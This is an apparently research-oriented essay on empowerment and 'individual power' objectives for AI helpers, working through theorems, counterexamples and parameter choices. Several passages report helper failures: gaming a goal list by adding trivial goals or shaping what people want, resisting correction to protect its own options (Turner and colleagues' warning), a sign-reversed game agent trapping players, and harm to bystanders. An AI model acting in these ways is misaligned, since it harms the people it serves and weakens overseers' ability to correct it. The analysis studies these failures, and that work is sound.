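Different figures would move the two thresholds, but the conflict has a general cause. A patient helper accepts fewer options now in return for more later. The student makes that trade by training, and the helper imposes it on the couple by taking the decision away from them. The objective contains nothing else that would distinguish the two cases. A helper that planned only for the present year would respect the couple's decision, but it would also advise everyone against training. Designers could protect the couple at any horizon by adding a rule against obstructing people's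 choices.

Having a child might also score higher than not having one. This would happen for any factor above about 0.98 if grown-up children helped their parents so much that the couple had 6 bits a year after the first eighteen years. A very patient helper would then stop obstructing couples who want a child, but it would have a reason to pressure couples who don't want one into having one. Two couples with the same options and the same behaviour so far get the same score at every horizon, even if one longs for a child and the other has never wanted one.

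## Does more influence mean that people reach their goals?

The two couples get the same score because the score doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The argument for raising it anyway is that people with more influence over what happens usually get more of what they want, whatever that is. Since 2024, researchers have tried to prove versions of this claim and have found cases where it fails.

### A theorem about average reward

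*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers what Myers and colleagues believe is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns effective empowerment, the version that depends on the person's actual behaviour:

$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)^{1/2} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

𝒥 is the total discounted reward the person gets, averaged over all the reward functions they might have. The number *e* is about 2.718, and information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The person is noisily rational, which means they choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value). A larger β makes them more likely to pick the better action. The theorem is meant to hold for every discount factor γ close enough to 1.

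If the inequality holds, a helper that raises effective empowerment raises a lower bound on the average reward. The average reward itself does not have to rise, because it may already be far above that bound.

The proof has three main steps:

1. When γ is near 1, the present action tells us about the later state only as a clue to the person's lasting aims, as we saw with long horizons. So the person's actions carry no more information about the distant future than about their reward function.
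2. A noisily rational person stays somewhat unpredictable even to somebody who knows their reward function. If they have *k* actions with values between 0 and 1, the entropy of their choice is at least log *k* − (β/*e*)². Their actions can therefore reveal at most (β/*e*)² nats about the reward function.
3. The paper tightens this limit to (β/*e*)² times the square of the average value of the person's actions, which gives the theorem.

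The third step is doubtful, because the entropy depends on the differences between the actions' values, and the average value can be much smaller than those differences. The conclusion also compares two limits. If both sides shrink to zero as γ approaches 1, we can't tell from the limits which side is larger when γ is below 1.

We can test the theorem on the earlier example of a person who chooses at every step which of two rooms to be in next. We set β to 1 and γ to 0.99, and centre the rewards on zero, as the paper describes. The rewards are scaled to a lifetime total of at most 1, so one choice of room changes the total by less than 0.01, and the person chooses almost at random. Their effective empowerment is the 0.007 bits calculated earlier, or 0.005 nats, whose square root is 0.07. Their average reward is about 0.0008, which makes the right-hand side 0.0003. The inequality fails, and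 by a larger factor as γ gets closer to 1.

The theorem holds on two other readings, but on those it has little to do with help. On the first, rewards start at zero instead of being centred on it, and the right-hand side becomes 0.18. Nearly all of that is reward the person would get by chance, and they would get as much on average if they were locked in one of the rooms. The second comes from Song and colleagues, who restate the theorem for language-model agents and add a bonus for unpredictable actions to the reward. The right-hand side is then about 25, almost entirely because of the bonus, which the person could also earn by pressing buttons that do nothing.

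The theorem therefore doesn't establish the link, although experiments give it some support. In Overcooked, the helper that Myers and colleagues trained earned more reward with a simulated cook than a randomly acting partner did in all three kitchens, for example 91 against 69 in the most cramped one. Song and colleagues treat the link as a hypothesis, and the correlations mentioned earlier mostly support it. But their reward is discounted, so it favours agents that finish quickly. On tasks that involved running an online shop, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded more often than GPT-4o (17 per cent of the time against 15) but had less empowerment (0.36 bits against 0.46). When GPT-4o succeeded, it needed fewer steps than o3, about 15 compared with 21.

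### An even spread of wishes

Even a sound version of the theorem would depend on its two assumptions. One is that the person can reach every state if they have enough time. The proof uses this assumption to make the distant future independent of the present, but it also rules out permanent harm, so the bound can't reassure people who worry that a helper might cause such harm.

The other assumption is the even spread of possible rewards mentioned earlier, which means that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. If one state has the person's house standing and another has it burned down, the person is assumed to be equally likely to prefer either. This is a prior over values, even though it doesn't mention any particular value. Myers and colleagues write that the argument also works for other priors, but then needs a correction term to favour states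 that are "more likely across the distribution" of rewards. Supplying that term would mean estimating what people tend to want.

The spread also changes when the designers divide a state in two, as the lamps in the study showed. Ji and colleagues propose a way to avoid this. Their agent acquires a set of skills, or ways of behaving, before it learns its reward function, and then picks the best skill. Each state's reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/*b*, where *b* is the state's weight and the weights sum to 1. They prove that the average reward from the best skill is at least about half the mutual information, in nats, between the skill and the later state. This bound doesn't require γ to be close to 1.

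The weights solve the splitting problem as long as designers who divide a state also divide its weight. If two rooms have a weight of ½ each, and the designers divide one into halves with a weight of ¼ each, the reward in each half has twice the variance that the whole room's reward had. An agent that divides its time equally between the halves averages the two rewards, which brings the variance back to its original level. If the designers instead give all three states a weight of ⅓, the reward from time in the divided room has half the variance of the reward from time in the other room. To keep the result the same, someone has to decide that the original rooms deserve equal weight, which is the kind of judgment the even spread seemed to avoid.

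These bounds also apply to an average over possible people. Suppose a helper can open either nine of ten rooms or only the tenth. If the person is equally likely to want each room, opening the nine is the right policy, and it serves 90 per cent of people. But it does nothing for someone who wants the tenth room, even if they make that obvious. Myers and colleagues suggest that the distribution could represent uncertainty about one person or a population of people with different aims. A company with a million customers can reasonably use an average as its standard, but a person with one helper has more reason to care about their own case.

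A higher bound also does not always mean a better result on average. In an example close to one that Ji and colleagues give, a hall has either two doors that always work or three that lead to the intended room 80 per cent of the time and to each of the other two rooms 10 per cent of the time. The two doors carry 1 bit of information and the three carry 0.66. But if the rewards in the rooms vary independently by the same amount, the best of the three doors gives a slightly higher reward on average, 0.59 standard deviations above the mean compared with 0.56 for the best of the two. A helper that maximised information would therefore choose the two-door hall, even though its average reward is lower.

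Another standard is performance in the worst case rather than on average. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved that the skills an agent learns by maximising mutual information are not optimal for every reward function. They do, however, give the agent the best starting point if an adversary picks the reward function, provided that the agent adapts to it in a particular way. This result concerns an agent preparing for its own tasks, not a helper preparing the world for somebody else.

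### From success to capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start from the other end, with people who have goals and either reach them or don't. Suppose the person has one of *N* equally likely goals, *G*, which the helper doesn't know. The trajectory ξ is the full sequence of states that follows from state *s*. Some trajectories satisfy a goal, none satisfies two, and no goal is satisfied at the start. They prove that

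$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s).$$

*B* is a floor that depends on how well the person can attain the possible goals. It rises with individual power, the measure by Heitzig and Potham that combines the person's chances of reaching each goal. In the simplest case, where *c* is the average chance of success,

$$B = \log_2 N - H_2(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1) \quad \text{for } c \ge 1/N.$$

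The floor follows from a guessing argument. An observer who watches the trajectory can guess that the person wanted whatever they got. If people reach their goals 90 per cent of the time, this guess is right at least 90 per cent of the time. Guessing that well requires information about the goal, and Fano's inequality gives the minimum amount, which is 0.53 bits with two possible goals and 1.37 bits with four. If the person always succeeds, the goal can be determined from the trajectory with certainty, and the floor rises to log<sub>2</sub> *N*.

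The second quantity, *I*(*G*; ξ | *s*), measures how much the trajectory reveals about the goal. It can't exceed the third, the directed information from the person's actual actions to the trajectory, because the goal affects the world only through what the person does. The proof needs directed information because people react to what they see, and the ordinary data-processing inequality doesn't apply when an action depends on earlier states as well as on the goal. The two quantities differ only by the noise and experimentation discussed earlier.

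Capacity comes last because it is a maximum over all the ways a person could act, including the way they actually do. The gap can be very wide. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) points out that the behaviour of someone pursuing a goal typically has low entropy. With four goals, a person who goes straight for what they want never needs more than 2 bits, even if their capacity in that environment is a thousand bits.

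The chain therefore guarantees only that people who can reach their goals have at least a certain amount of influence. People with a lot of influence may still be unable to reach any goal.

### Seven switches and four rooms

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a simple world. A person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms, and each of their possible goals is to enter one of them. The world also has a board of seven switches that nobody cares about. The helper can either make the switches work, which blocks the rooms, or open the rooms, which freezes the switches. The person has three steps.

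If the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each of the three steps. That gives 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. If the rooms are open, the person can enter any of the four on the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout. That gives only 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

| | Switches work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
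| Information the person's actual actions carry | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Information the trajectory reveals about the goal | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of reaching the goal | 0% | 100% |

A helper that maximises capacity will choose the switches over the open rooms and make every goal unattainable. Counting end states instead of trajectories wouldn't change its choice. The person can leave the switches in 64 arrangements (6 bits), while the open rooms give five end states (2.32 bits). Adding switches makes the gap as large as we like.

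This example is compatible with the idea behind Theorem 3.1, despite appearing to contradict it. There are five locations and 128 arrangements of the board, so the world has 640 states. If people's wishes were spread evenly over those states, most people would care how the switches were set. Working switches put 64 states within reach, so 10 per cent of these people could get to their favourite state, compared with fewer than 1 per cent with open rooms, which put only five states within reach. The switches would therefore help that population more. They are useless in the example because all four goals depend only on location, so the assumption of an even spread is false.

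The theorem also concerns effective empowerment, which measures the information in a person's actual actions. If the person keeps trying the blocked doors, their actions have no effect, so a helper that maximises this measure will correctly open the rooms. But if they give up and flip switches at random, their actions carry up to 9 bits, compared with 2 bits if the rooms were open and they went straight to the one they wanted. A helper that learned from this behaviour would have a reason to keep the doors shut.

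### Swapping the buttons

The second counterexample shows a different weakness in effective empowerment. Suppose a person has two possible goals, tea or coffee, and a button for each. The interface does what they intend 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in the same way whichever button they pressed. An observer learns the goal whenever the interface works, so the trajectory reveals 0.9 bits. Now suppose somebody swaps the wires, so that a person who wants tea gets coffee and vice versa.

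The trajectory still reveals 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out the goal from the drink as easily as before, but the person's success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero. Only the floor *B* reflects this, falling from 0.53 bits to 0. Capacity and effective empowerment ignore the names of the outcomes, as they did when the designers relabelled the rooms, but which drink arrives matters to somebody who ordered tea. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no statistic that ignores the pairing of goals with outcomes can guarantee any success.

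After a few wrong drinks, most people would learn to press the other button and would again succeed 90 per cent of the time. The noisily rational person in Theorem 3.1 would never be misled by the swap, because they are defined as knowing what each action is worth with the helper they actually have. The swap therefore matters most when people get only one attempt or when there are too many buttons to relearn. Reddy, Levine and Dragan, whom Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite, studied interfaces that have this problem when somebody shuffles the key bindings. They added a second term to the objective, on the assumption that people give noisier commands through a confusing interface. The fix is plausible for somebody at a keyboard, but it relies on an assumption about how people behave when they are confused.

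### Fifty thousand random states

Both counterexamples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in ordinary conditions. In the 1,000 random environments described earlier, the chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, capacity was 0.585 bits, the outcome carried 0.497 bits of information about the goal, and the floor was 0.274 bits. Of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the goal, 1.69 were lost to noise and another 0.14 were lost because two goals sometimes called for the same action.

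The state with the highest capacity also ranked first for what the outcome reveals in 57.8 per cent of environments. The state with the highest floor did so in only 41.8 per cent. Here too the disagreements were mostly mild, and that state was on average at the 96.4th percentile for what the outcome reveals.

The most relevant comparison for a helper is between capacity and the floor, because in this setting the floor ranks states by the person's average chance of success. Their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. For two random states from the same environment, capacity therefore favours the one with the better chance of success about 79 per cent of the time. More influence usually means more success in these environments, but a helper that relied on capacity would get roughly one comparison in five wrong.

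Real homes and offices would probably produce more errors. The setup makes every outcome a goal, which the researchers warn favours agreement. It also scrambles nothing, so neither problem in the counterexamples can arise. Agreement was weaker in larger environments. The correlation between capacity and what the outcome revealed fell from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

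### What a guarantee has to know

Any guarantee that influence leads to success depends on which differences between outcomes matter to people. When rewards vary more in some directions than in others, Ji and colleagues' bound shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the reward in the direction where it varies least. If people don't care at all about some difference, the bound falls to zero. They also prove that the loss can be real. Suppose everybody likes a thousand rooms equally, and people differ only in how much they like the hall. Somebody who can choose among the rooms gains nothing from the choice, even though it carries about 10 bits.

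It must also be clear which outcome satisfies which goal, or a swapped interface will look as good as a working one. Theorem 3.1 meets this requirement by assuming that the person knows how the world works, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues meet it by defining each goal as a set of trajectories. Their floor also needs a model of how the person would act under each goal. If that model is wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply to the actual person.

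Some of this knowledge can come from records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound that uses only two statistics from a deployed system: how often people reach the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the possible goals an average trajectory satisfies. It works even when goals overlap, and a company could use it to check whether its users are losing control. But somebody has to label which goals each trajectory satisfies and which one the person was pursuing. The researchers also advise against training a helper on this measure, because doing so would corrupt it.

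To meet these requirements, the helper doesn't have to guess what a particular person wants at the moment. On the board with seven switches, it would only need to know that people might want to enter any of the rooms and don't care about the switches. This is knowledge of human values, but it is much easier to get than knowledge of which room this person wants to enter.

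## Can the value judgments be stated openly as parameters?

Heitzig and Potham propose a helper that has an explicit list of goals a person might have, called a *goal family*, and a model of how the person would act under each one. The helper holds no belief about which goal the person actually has. Designers also set several numbers that Heitzig and Potham call "normative parameters", such as how much a reliable chance of success should count.

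### From goals to a score

A goal in this scheme is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the study. The person's *goal-attainment capability* for a goal *g* is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g, \\ 0 & \text{if everything ends in } s \text{ without } g, \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The average is over the next state *s*′, assuming the person pursues *g* and the helper and everyone else follow their usual policies. Capability is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried, discounted for delay. If they can always reach a room in three steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, their capability is 0.99<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.97.

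*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals in the family *G*:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in G} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Suppose a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms. The family contains five goals, which are being in the hall and being in each of the rooms, and delays are too short to matter. The person's power is log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits if every door is locked, because they can only stay in the hall, and log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits if every door is open. If one of the open doors instead jams half the time and the person gets only one try, that room contributes ¼ instead of 1 when ζ = 2, and their power falls to 2.09 bits.

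An earlier version of the paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested the approach in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Every open square was on the list of goals, so the list included the true goal and no distractions. The result is evidence that the objective can produce useful help when the list is right, but it doesn't show how well the robot would cope with a poor list.

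### Value judgments among the axioms

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from axioms. For capability, their axioms leave several formulas open, and they choose the simplest, which they describe as a pragmatic choice. They use the word "normative" for the parameters, but several of the axioms are value judgments too:

| Axiom | What it requires | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
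| Coverage | Every state belongs to at least one goal | Mostly structural |
| Consequentialism | Capability depends only on how likely each course of events is | Normative |
| Neutrality | Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to | Normative |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher | Normative |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing | Structural |
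| Reliability | Moving capability from a harder goal to an easier one raises power | Normative |
| Additivity | Power in two unrelated parts of life adds up | Structural |

Coverage prevents designers from leaving out states they haven't thought about, but it is a weak requirement. A family whose only goal contains every possible state satisfies it, and everybody then has 0 bits of power whatever happens. Coverage also requires including harmful states, so a helper can gain by giving people the means to harm themselves. Heitzig and Potham expect a helper whose objective includes later power to provide such means only if the person will most probably not use them for harming themselves.

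Consequentialism is a value judgment, although it sounds technical. Under it, the score is the same whether a person cooks dinner or the helper serves it, unless the family lists cooking as a goal, and some people would care a great deal about that difference.

Neutrality and independence lead back to counting options, the measure that troubled Pattanaik and Xu. If every goal is either certain or impossible, individual power is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals. Two cars then count for as much as a car and a train if the family includes each car as a separate goal.

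The family can repair some of this, however. It can rank walking home above hopping home even when each is the only option, which capacity can't do. If designers list "at home" and "at home without sore legs" as separate goals, walking attains both and scores 1 bit, while hopping attains only the first and scores 0. This works because the designers put a judgment about sore legs on the list.

The reliability axiom is the most contestable. Suppose someone has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the cinema if they try and a 40 per cent chance of reaching a clinic. The axiom implies that they would have more power if the cinema became certain and the clinic impossible. The sum inside the logarithm would rise from 0.52 to 1 when ζ = 2. The helper cannot give the clinic more weight, because it must be neutral between goals.

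The parameter ζ determines how strong this preference is. Suppose the helper can arrange either a taxi that always reaches two places or a bus pass that gives a 60 per cent chance of reaching each of five. The taxi contributes 2 to the sum, and the bus pass contributes 5 × 0.6<sup>ζ</sup>, which is 2.32 when ζ = 1.5 and 1.8 when ζ = 2. The helper will choose the bus pass when ζ = 1.5 and the taxi when ζ = 2. Facts about transport can't settle which value is right, because that depends on whether the person would rather be certain of reaching two places or likely to reach each of five. Choosing ζ relocates the value-learning problem, although anybody who reads the specification can see and dispute the choice.

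Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, mainly because it makes two cases symmetrical. A person who can bring about any of *k* outcomes for certain has log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits of power. A person whose actions make no difference, while chance picks each outcome with probability 1/*k*, has (1 − ζ) log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits, which is the negative of the first figure when ζ = 2. But the coverage axiom rules out negative power, because the person's current state always belongs to some goal and contributes at least 1 to the sum. With the hall and four rooms on the list, the figures at ζ = 2 are 2.32 and 0.32 bits, which are not symmetrical. The argument fits the 2025 version better, since that version required only that every possible course of events satisfy a goal. In either version, symmetry is mathematically convenient but gives no reason to think that people want that much reliability.

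### How long should a menu be?

One advantage of individual power over capacity is that a longer menu can lower the score. Suppose the helper offers *k* options, each of which leads to a different goal. The person is noisily rational, as in Theorem 3.1, so they pick the option they want *e*<sup>β</sup> times as often as any particular other option. Their capability for each goal and their power are then

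$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}, \qquad I = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 C.$$

The first term of *I* rises as the menu gets longer and the second falls, because every extra option is another chance to go wrong. The score is highest when

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With β = 3, the best menu has about 19 options at ζ = 2 and about 10 at ζ = 3. The person and the options are the same in both cases, so changing this one value judgment from 2 to 3 cuts the menu by about half.

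Substituting the best *k* into the formula for *C* shows that ζ largely sets the person's chance of getting what they want, which is close to 1 − 1/ζ unless β is small. At ζ = 2, the helper adds options until the person picks the right one only about half the time (53 per cent with 19 options). A more accurate person gets a longer menu but still makes about as many mistakes. With β = 5, for example, the menu has about 147 options and the person is right 50 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham say their helper will avoid overwhelming people with too many options, but many people would probably find these menus overwhelming. To make the person right 90 per cent of the time, the designers would have to set ζ to about 10.

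Errors in β matter as well. If the helper assumes that β is 3 when it is really 2, it will still offer 19 options. The person will choose correctly only 29 per cent of the time, and the best menu for them would have had six options. We can measure β by asking people to find a particular item in a list and counting their mistakes. It is harder to estimate from everyday behaviour, because an odd choice may reflect a mistake or an unusual goal. The form of the model also matters. If a person makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time however long the menu is, their capability stays at 0.9, and the helper will again add options without limit. Psychologists can test which model is more accurate, but no experiment on people's mistakes can settle ζ.

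### How often should the helper ask?

In Heitzig and Potham's second example, a person wants the helper to do either A or B and gives the wrong instruction with probability ε. The helper commits in advance to acting only after *k* matching instructions (one order and *k* − 1 confirmations). If the instructions don't all match, the procedure starts again.

The probability that a round produces the right action is (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>, and the probability that it produces the wrong one is ε<sup>*k*</sup>. Otherwise there is another round, so with *q* = 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup> − ε<sup>*k*</sup>, the person's capability for either goal is

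$$C = \frac{\gamma^k (1-\varepsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma^k q}.$$

For an error rate of 10 per cent, this gives:

| Instructions required | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.810** | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.768 | **0.964** | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.662 | 0.958 | **0.995** |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the helper therefore obeys only after two instructions, an order and one confirmation. (The 2025 version reported two confirmations for the same figures.) A helper that maximised capacity would have no reason to ask, because capacity doesn't account for mistakes.

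As the error rate rises, the best number of times to ask for confirmation can rise at first and then fall, because people who make many mistakes will also often fail to confirm a correct order.

The value of ζ makes no difference here, since the two goals are always equally attainable. The result depends on γ, which sets how bad a delay is for the person. Part of this may be a matter of fact. Heitzig and Potham discount goals that the person has yet to reach because goals can become irrelevant over time. If γ stood only for the chance that the person still wants the same thing one step later, a company could estimate it from how often its customers cancel orders. But if γ also stands for how much the person dislikes answering questions, designers have to weigh that irritation against the harm of a mistake. Some mistakes are also more harmful than others, so most people would want more confirmations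 before the helper deletes their photographs than before it switches on a lamp, but a neutral helper treats the two goals alike.

### What goes on the list

Designers can state each parameter as a single number, but the goal family may contain thousands of entries, and how designers divide the goals affects what the helper does. Suppose the person is in the hall and the helper can unlock either the garden or both the study and the kitchen. If each place is one goal, counting the hall, unlocking the study and kitchen gives log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits and unlocking the garden gives 1 bit. If the designers instead list the garden's pond, roses, bench and lawn as separate goals, unlocking the garden gives log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits, and the helper unlocks it first. A neutral helper treats all the listed goals equally, but the designers still have to decide whether to list the garden as one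 goal or four.

Dividing a goal can also lower the score. If the designers list "in the garden in the rain" and "in the garden when it is dry", and each kind of weather is equally likely, the person can attain each goal only half the time. With ζ = 2, the garden then contributes 2 × ¼ = ½ to the sum instead of 1. The helper would unlock a second study instead of the garden, only because the designers included the weather in the outdoor goals. Mutual information avoids this problem because it ignores differences that the person can't influence.

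Heitzig and Potham recognise that a family can distort the score if some goals come in many more variations than others or are much broader. In an appendix, they suggest removing the separate list and making every state its own goal. If no state can be reached by more than one route, individual power then follows from the world model alone:

$$2^{I(s)} = 1 + \gamma^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)^{\zeta}\, 2^{I(s')}.$$

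Here *P*(*s*′ | *s*) is the probability that the person reaches *s*′ next if they aim for it. The 1 stands for the current state, and the remaining terms add up everything the person could go on to reach. The helper no longer has to sum over a list of goals, so the calculation is also faster.

This fix removes the designers' list but not the judgment it contained. The state representation now determines the goals, so the garden is again worth less if the representation records the weather. The 2025 version had rejected single-state goals as "implausibly specific", partly because they behave badly when designers refine the world model. If people can reach the same state by several routes, the appendix counts each possible continuation of events as a goal, so each route counts separately and the helper has a reason to open door D.

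The seven switches also become attractive again. If they work, there are 585 possible continuations of up to three steps, including the one in which nothing has happened yet. If the rooms are open instead, there are 28. Without discounting, the person would have 9.2 bits of power with the switches and 4.8 with the rooms, so the helper would block the rooms. With a family that listed only the hall and the four rooms, the person would have 0 bits with the switches and 2.32 with the rooms, so the helper would open the rooms. Individual power did better than capacity in this case because of the judgment that nobody cares about the switches, and the automatic family leaves that judgment out.

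The helper might also be able to influence a learned family. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of objective "can game that choice". In November 2026, they announced a companion manuscript on this failure and an architectural fix.

The formula can be gamed by adding goals, because any new goal that the person has some chance of attaining raises the sum. If two of the four rooms are locked, unlocking them raises the person's power from log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits to 2.32. Adding 100 trivial goals, such as blinking in the next minute, raises it to 6.69 while the two rooms stay locked. A helper that learned its list of goals from what people say they want might also raise the sum by encouraging them to want things that are easy to get.

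Designers could prevent both by fixing the list before the helper acts, but a fixed list can still contain too many trivial goals. With the 100 extra goals, the person would lose only 0.06 bits instead of 2.32 if the helper locked all four rooms. Open rooms would still score higher than locked ones, but the loss would seem negligible compared with anything else the helper had to consider. Heitzig and Potham include the choice of goals among the possible sources of "wishful thinking" and call for independent researchers to try to break the system.

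### A scale from empowerment to assistance

Heitzig and Potham also describe a middle ground between their approach and assistance games. They would replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by a changing belief about what the person wants:

$$I_p(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in G} p(g)\, C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

If *p* gives every goal the same weight, this differs from individual power only by a constant, as long as the family stays the same. If *p* puts all its weight on one goal, the helper maximises the person's chance of attaining that goal. Between these extremes, the designers can adjust how quickly the helper learns about the person's goals and how quickly it forgets.

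The helper described earlier can open either nine of ten rooms or only the tenth. It should open the tenth if it gives that room a probability above one half of being the person's goal. In this example, it starts by giving each room a probability of 10 per cent, and it treats each step the person takes towards the tenth room as four times as likely if that room is the goal. The probability rises to 31 per cent after one step and 64 per cent after two, so a helper that learns in the ordinary way will then open the tenth room. If the designers blend the learned probabilities with the original equal ones, the helper will open the tenth room after two steps only if the original ones get less than about a quarter of the weight.

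The helper would need little extra to learn in this way. To calculate capability, it already uses the probability that the person will take each action under each goal, and Bayes' rule uses the same probabilities to infer the goal from an action. Heitzig and Potham's helper is therefore goal-agnostic only because its designers chose not to have it infer goals. It also relies on the kind of human model whose errors helped to motivate goal-agnostic help, although an error now distorts its estimate of what the person can do rather than what they want.

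Work on assistance games leads to a similar scale from the other end. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied a helper that doesn't know the true reward *R* until the person reveals it at some random later time. If the chance of being told is *p* at each step, the best policy until then maximises

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s)].$$

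The first average is of the state's immediate reward, and *V*\*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*) is the most the helper could earn from that state once it knew *R*. Both averages are over the rewards the person might reveal. One of the paper's examples is a driver without a passenger, who should wait where it is easy to pick up a range of likely customers. If the average immediate reward is the same in every state, only the second term affects the choice, and keeping options open is the optimal policy in an assistance game.

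Suppose a household robot can wait in the garage, where its work is worth 0.1 more per step on average, or in the hall, where the average value of *V*\* is 1 higher. It should wait in the hall if *p* is above 1/11, that is, if it expects to learn the goal within eleven steps. The case for keeping options open is therefore strongest when the helper doesn't know the goal yet but expects to learn it soon. This supports Heitzig and Potham's middle ground only in part, because the result concerns the helper's own options. Turner and colleagues warn that a helper that protects its own options may stop people from correcting it.

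All these methods need a distribution over goals or tasks, even if it is uniform. *Be Considerate* (2021) proposes rewarding an agent for leaving other agents able to carry out their options. If the list of options is finite and all have equal weight, the extra reward is proportional to the number still available, so counting options is equivalent to using a uniform distribution. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for staying able to perform tasks it might later receive, and suggests learning the distribution of those tasks from human feedback. That would be a form of value learning, but about what people in general might want rather than what one person wants now.

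## Whose options should the helper protect?

A goal family describes what people might want, but designers must also specify whose power the helper should increase. Empowerment methods require the same choice. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls the choice of whom to empower a key consideration and urges care, given how unequally societies have distributed power.

That paper assumes the helper assists a single person, and treats this as equivalent to empowering everyone other than the helper. Pooling people this way already involves a judgment about fairness. If two people's choices affect separate things, their pooled score is the sum of their individual scores in bits. A household where one person has 16 options and the other has one scores 4 bits, the same as a household where each person has four options. A helper that maximised the pooled score would have no reason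 to prefer the second household.

### Reversing the sign

The same paper warns that designers could easily reverse the sign of the objective, so that the "assistive" agent minimises somebody's empowerment, perhaps a political opponent's. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius had already built such an agent in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018). Their opponent in a dungeon game looked three steps ahead and acted to raise its own empowerment and lower the player's. In earlier work, the same framework had produced a friendly companion by having the agent raise the player's empowerment instead.

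The opponent pushed the player off a platform into the surrounding lava and blocked every way back. When the researchers gave the opponent the ability to heal, it still pushed the player in, but then healed them just enough to keep them alive but too weak to return.

The opponent had no model of the player's goal. An adversary that works by thwarting people's goals must first learn what they are, but this one needed only what a goal-agnostic helper needs. Not having to infer goals therefore makes it easier to harm people as well as to help them.

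### Harm to bystanders

A helper can also take away people's options when nobody intends it to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies a helper that serves one user while a bystander shares the space. It defines bystander disempowerment as

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

where *J<sub>B</sub>* is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with discounting. π<sub>A</sub> is the trained helper's policy and π<sub>ref</sub> is a reference policy, such as acting at random. The helper disempowers the bystander if *D<sub>B</sub>* is positive.

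Whether a helper counts as harming a bystander can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the bystander would score 20 bits with an idle helper, 14 with a random one that scatters boxes, and 16 with the trained one. The trained helper leaves the bystander 4 bits worse off than the idle helper would, but 2 bits better off than the random one would. Choosing the fairer comparison means deciding what the bystander was entitled to.

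The paper also gives a sufficient condition for harm. An action is a trade-off if, compared with the reference, it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. A typical example is closing off a hallway that the bystander needs. Let η be the discounted number of extra times the trained helper takes such actions, and let ε be the most the bystander gains from everything else the helper does. According to the theorem, the helper disempowers the bystander if ηδ > ε.

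The idea is reasonable, but the sum can count the same loss many times. Suppose the bystander has 1 bit at each step while a door is open and none while it is shut, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reference helper would open the door on its first move, while the trained helper keeps it shut. The bystander loses 9 discounted bits, but the theorem's sum counts those 9 bits again at every step, for a discounted total of 90. If the helper did this in some buildings and brought the bystander larger benefits in others, it could meet the condition for harm and still leave the bystander better off on average.

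The experiments don't depend on the theorem. They use Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each plan a route to a goal square, and a new goal appears when they reach it. Helpers with a body can push or pull only the boxes next to them, while helpers without one can move any box. In some versions, the helper can also freeze the bystander.

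Disempowerment occurred in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the helper's objective and abilities. The rate was highest with a helper that inferred the user's goal and lowest with one that had the same abilities but maximised the user's empowerment. Greater abilities did not always increase the harm.

The comparison therefore favours empowerment, perhaps because clearing space for one person often clears it for others too, while a helper that optimises for only one route has no reason to keep others open. But the metric may also favour empowerment, since the paper measures harm to the bystander in the same units that the empowerment helper maximises for the user.

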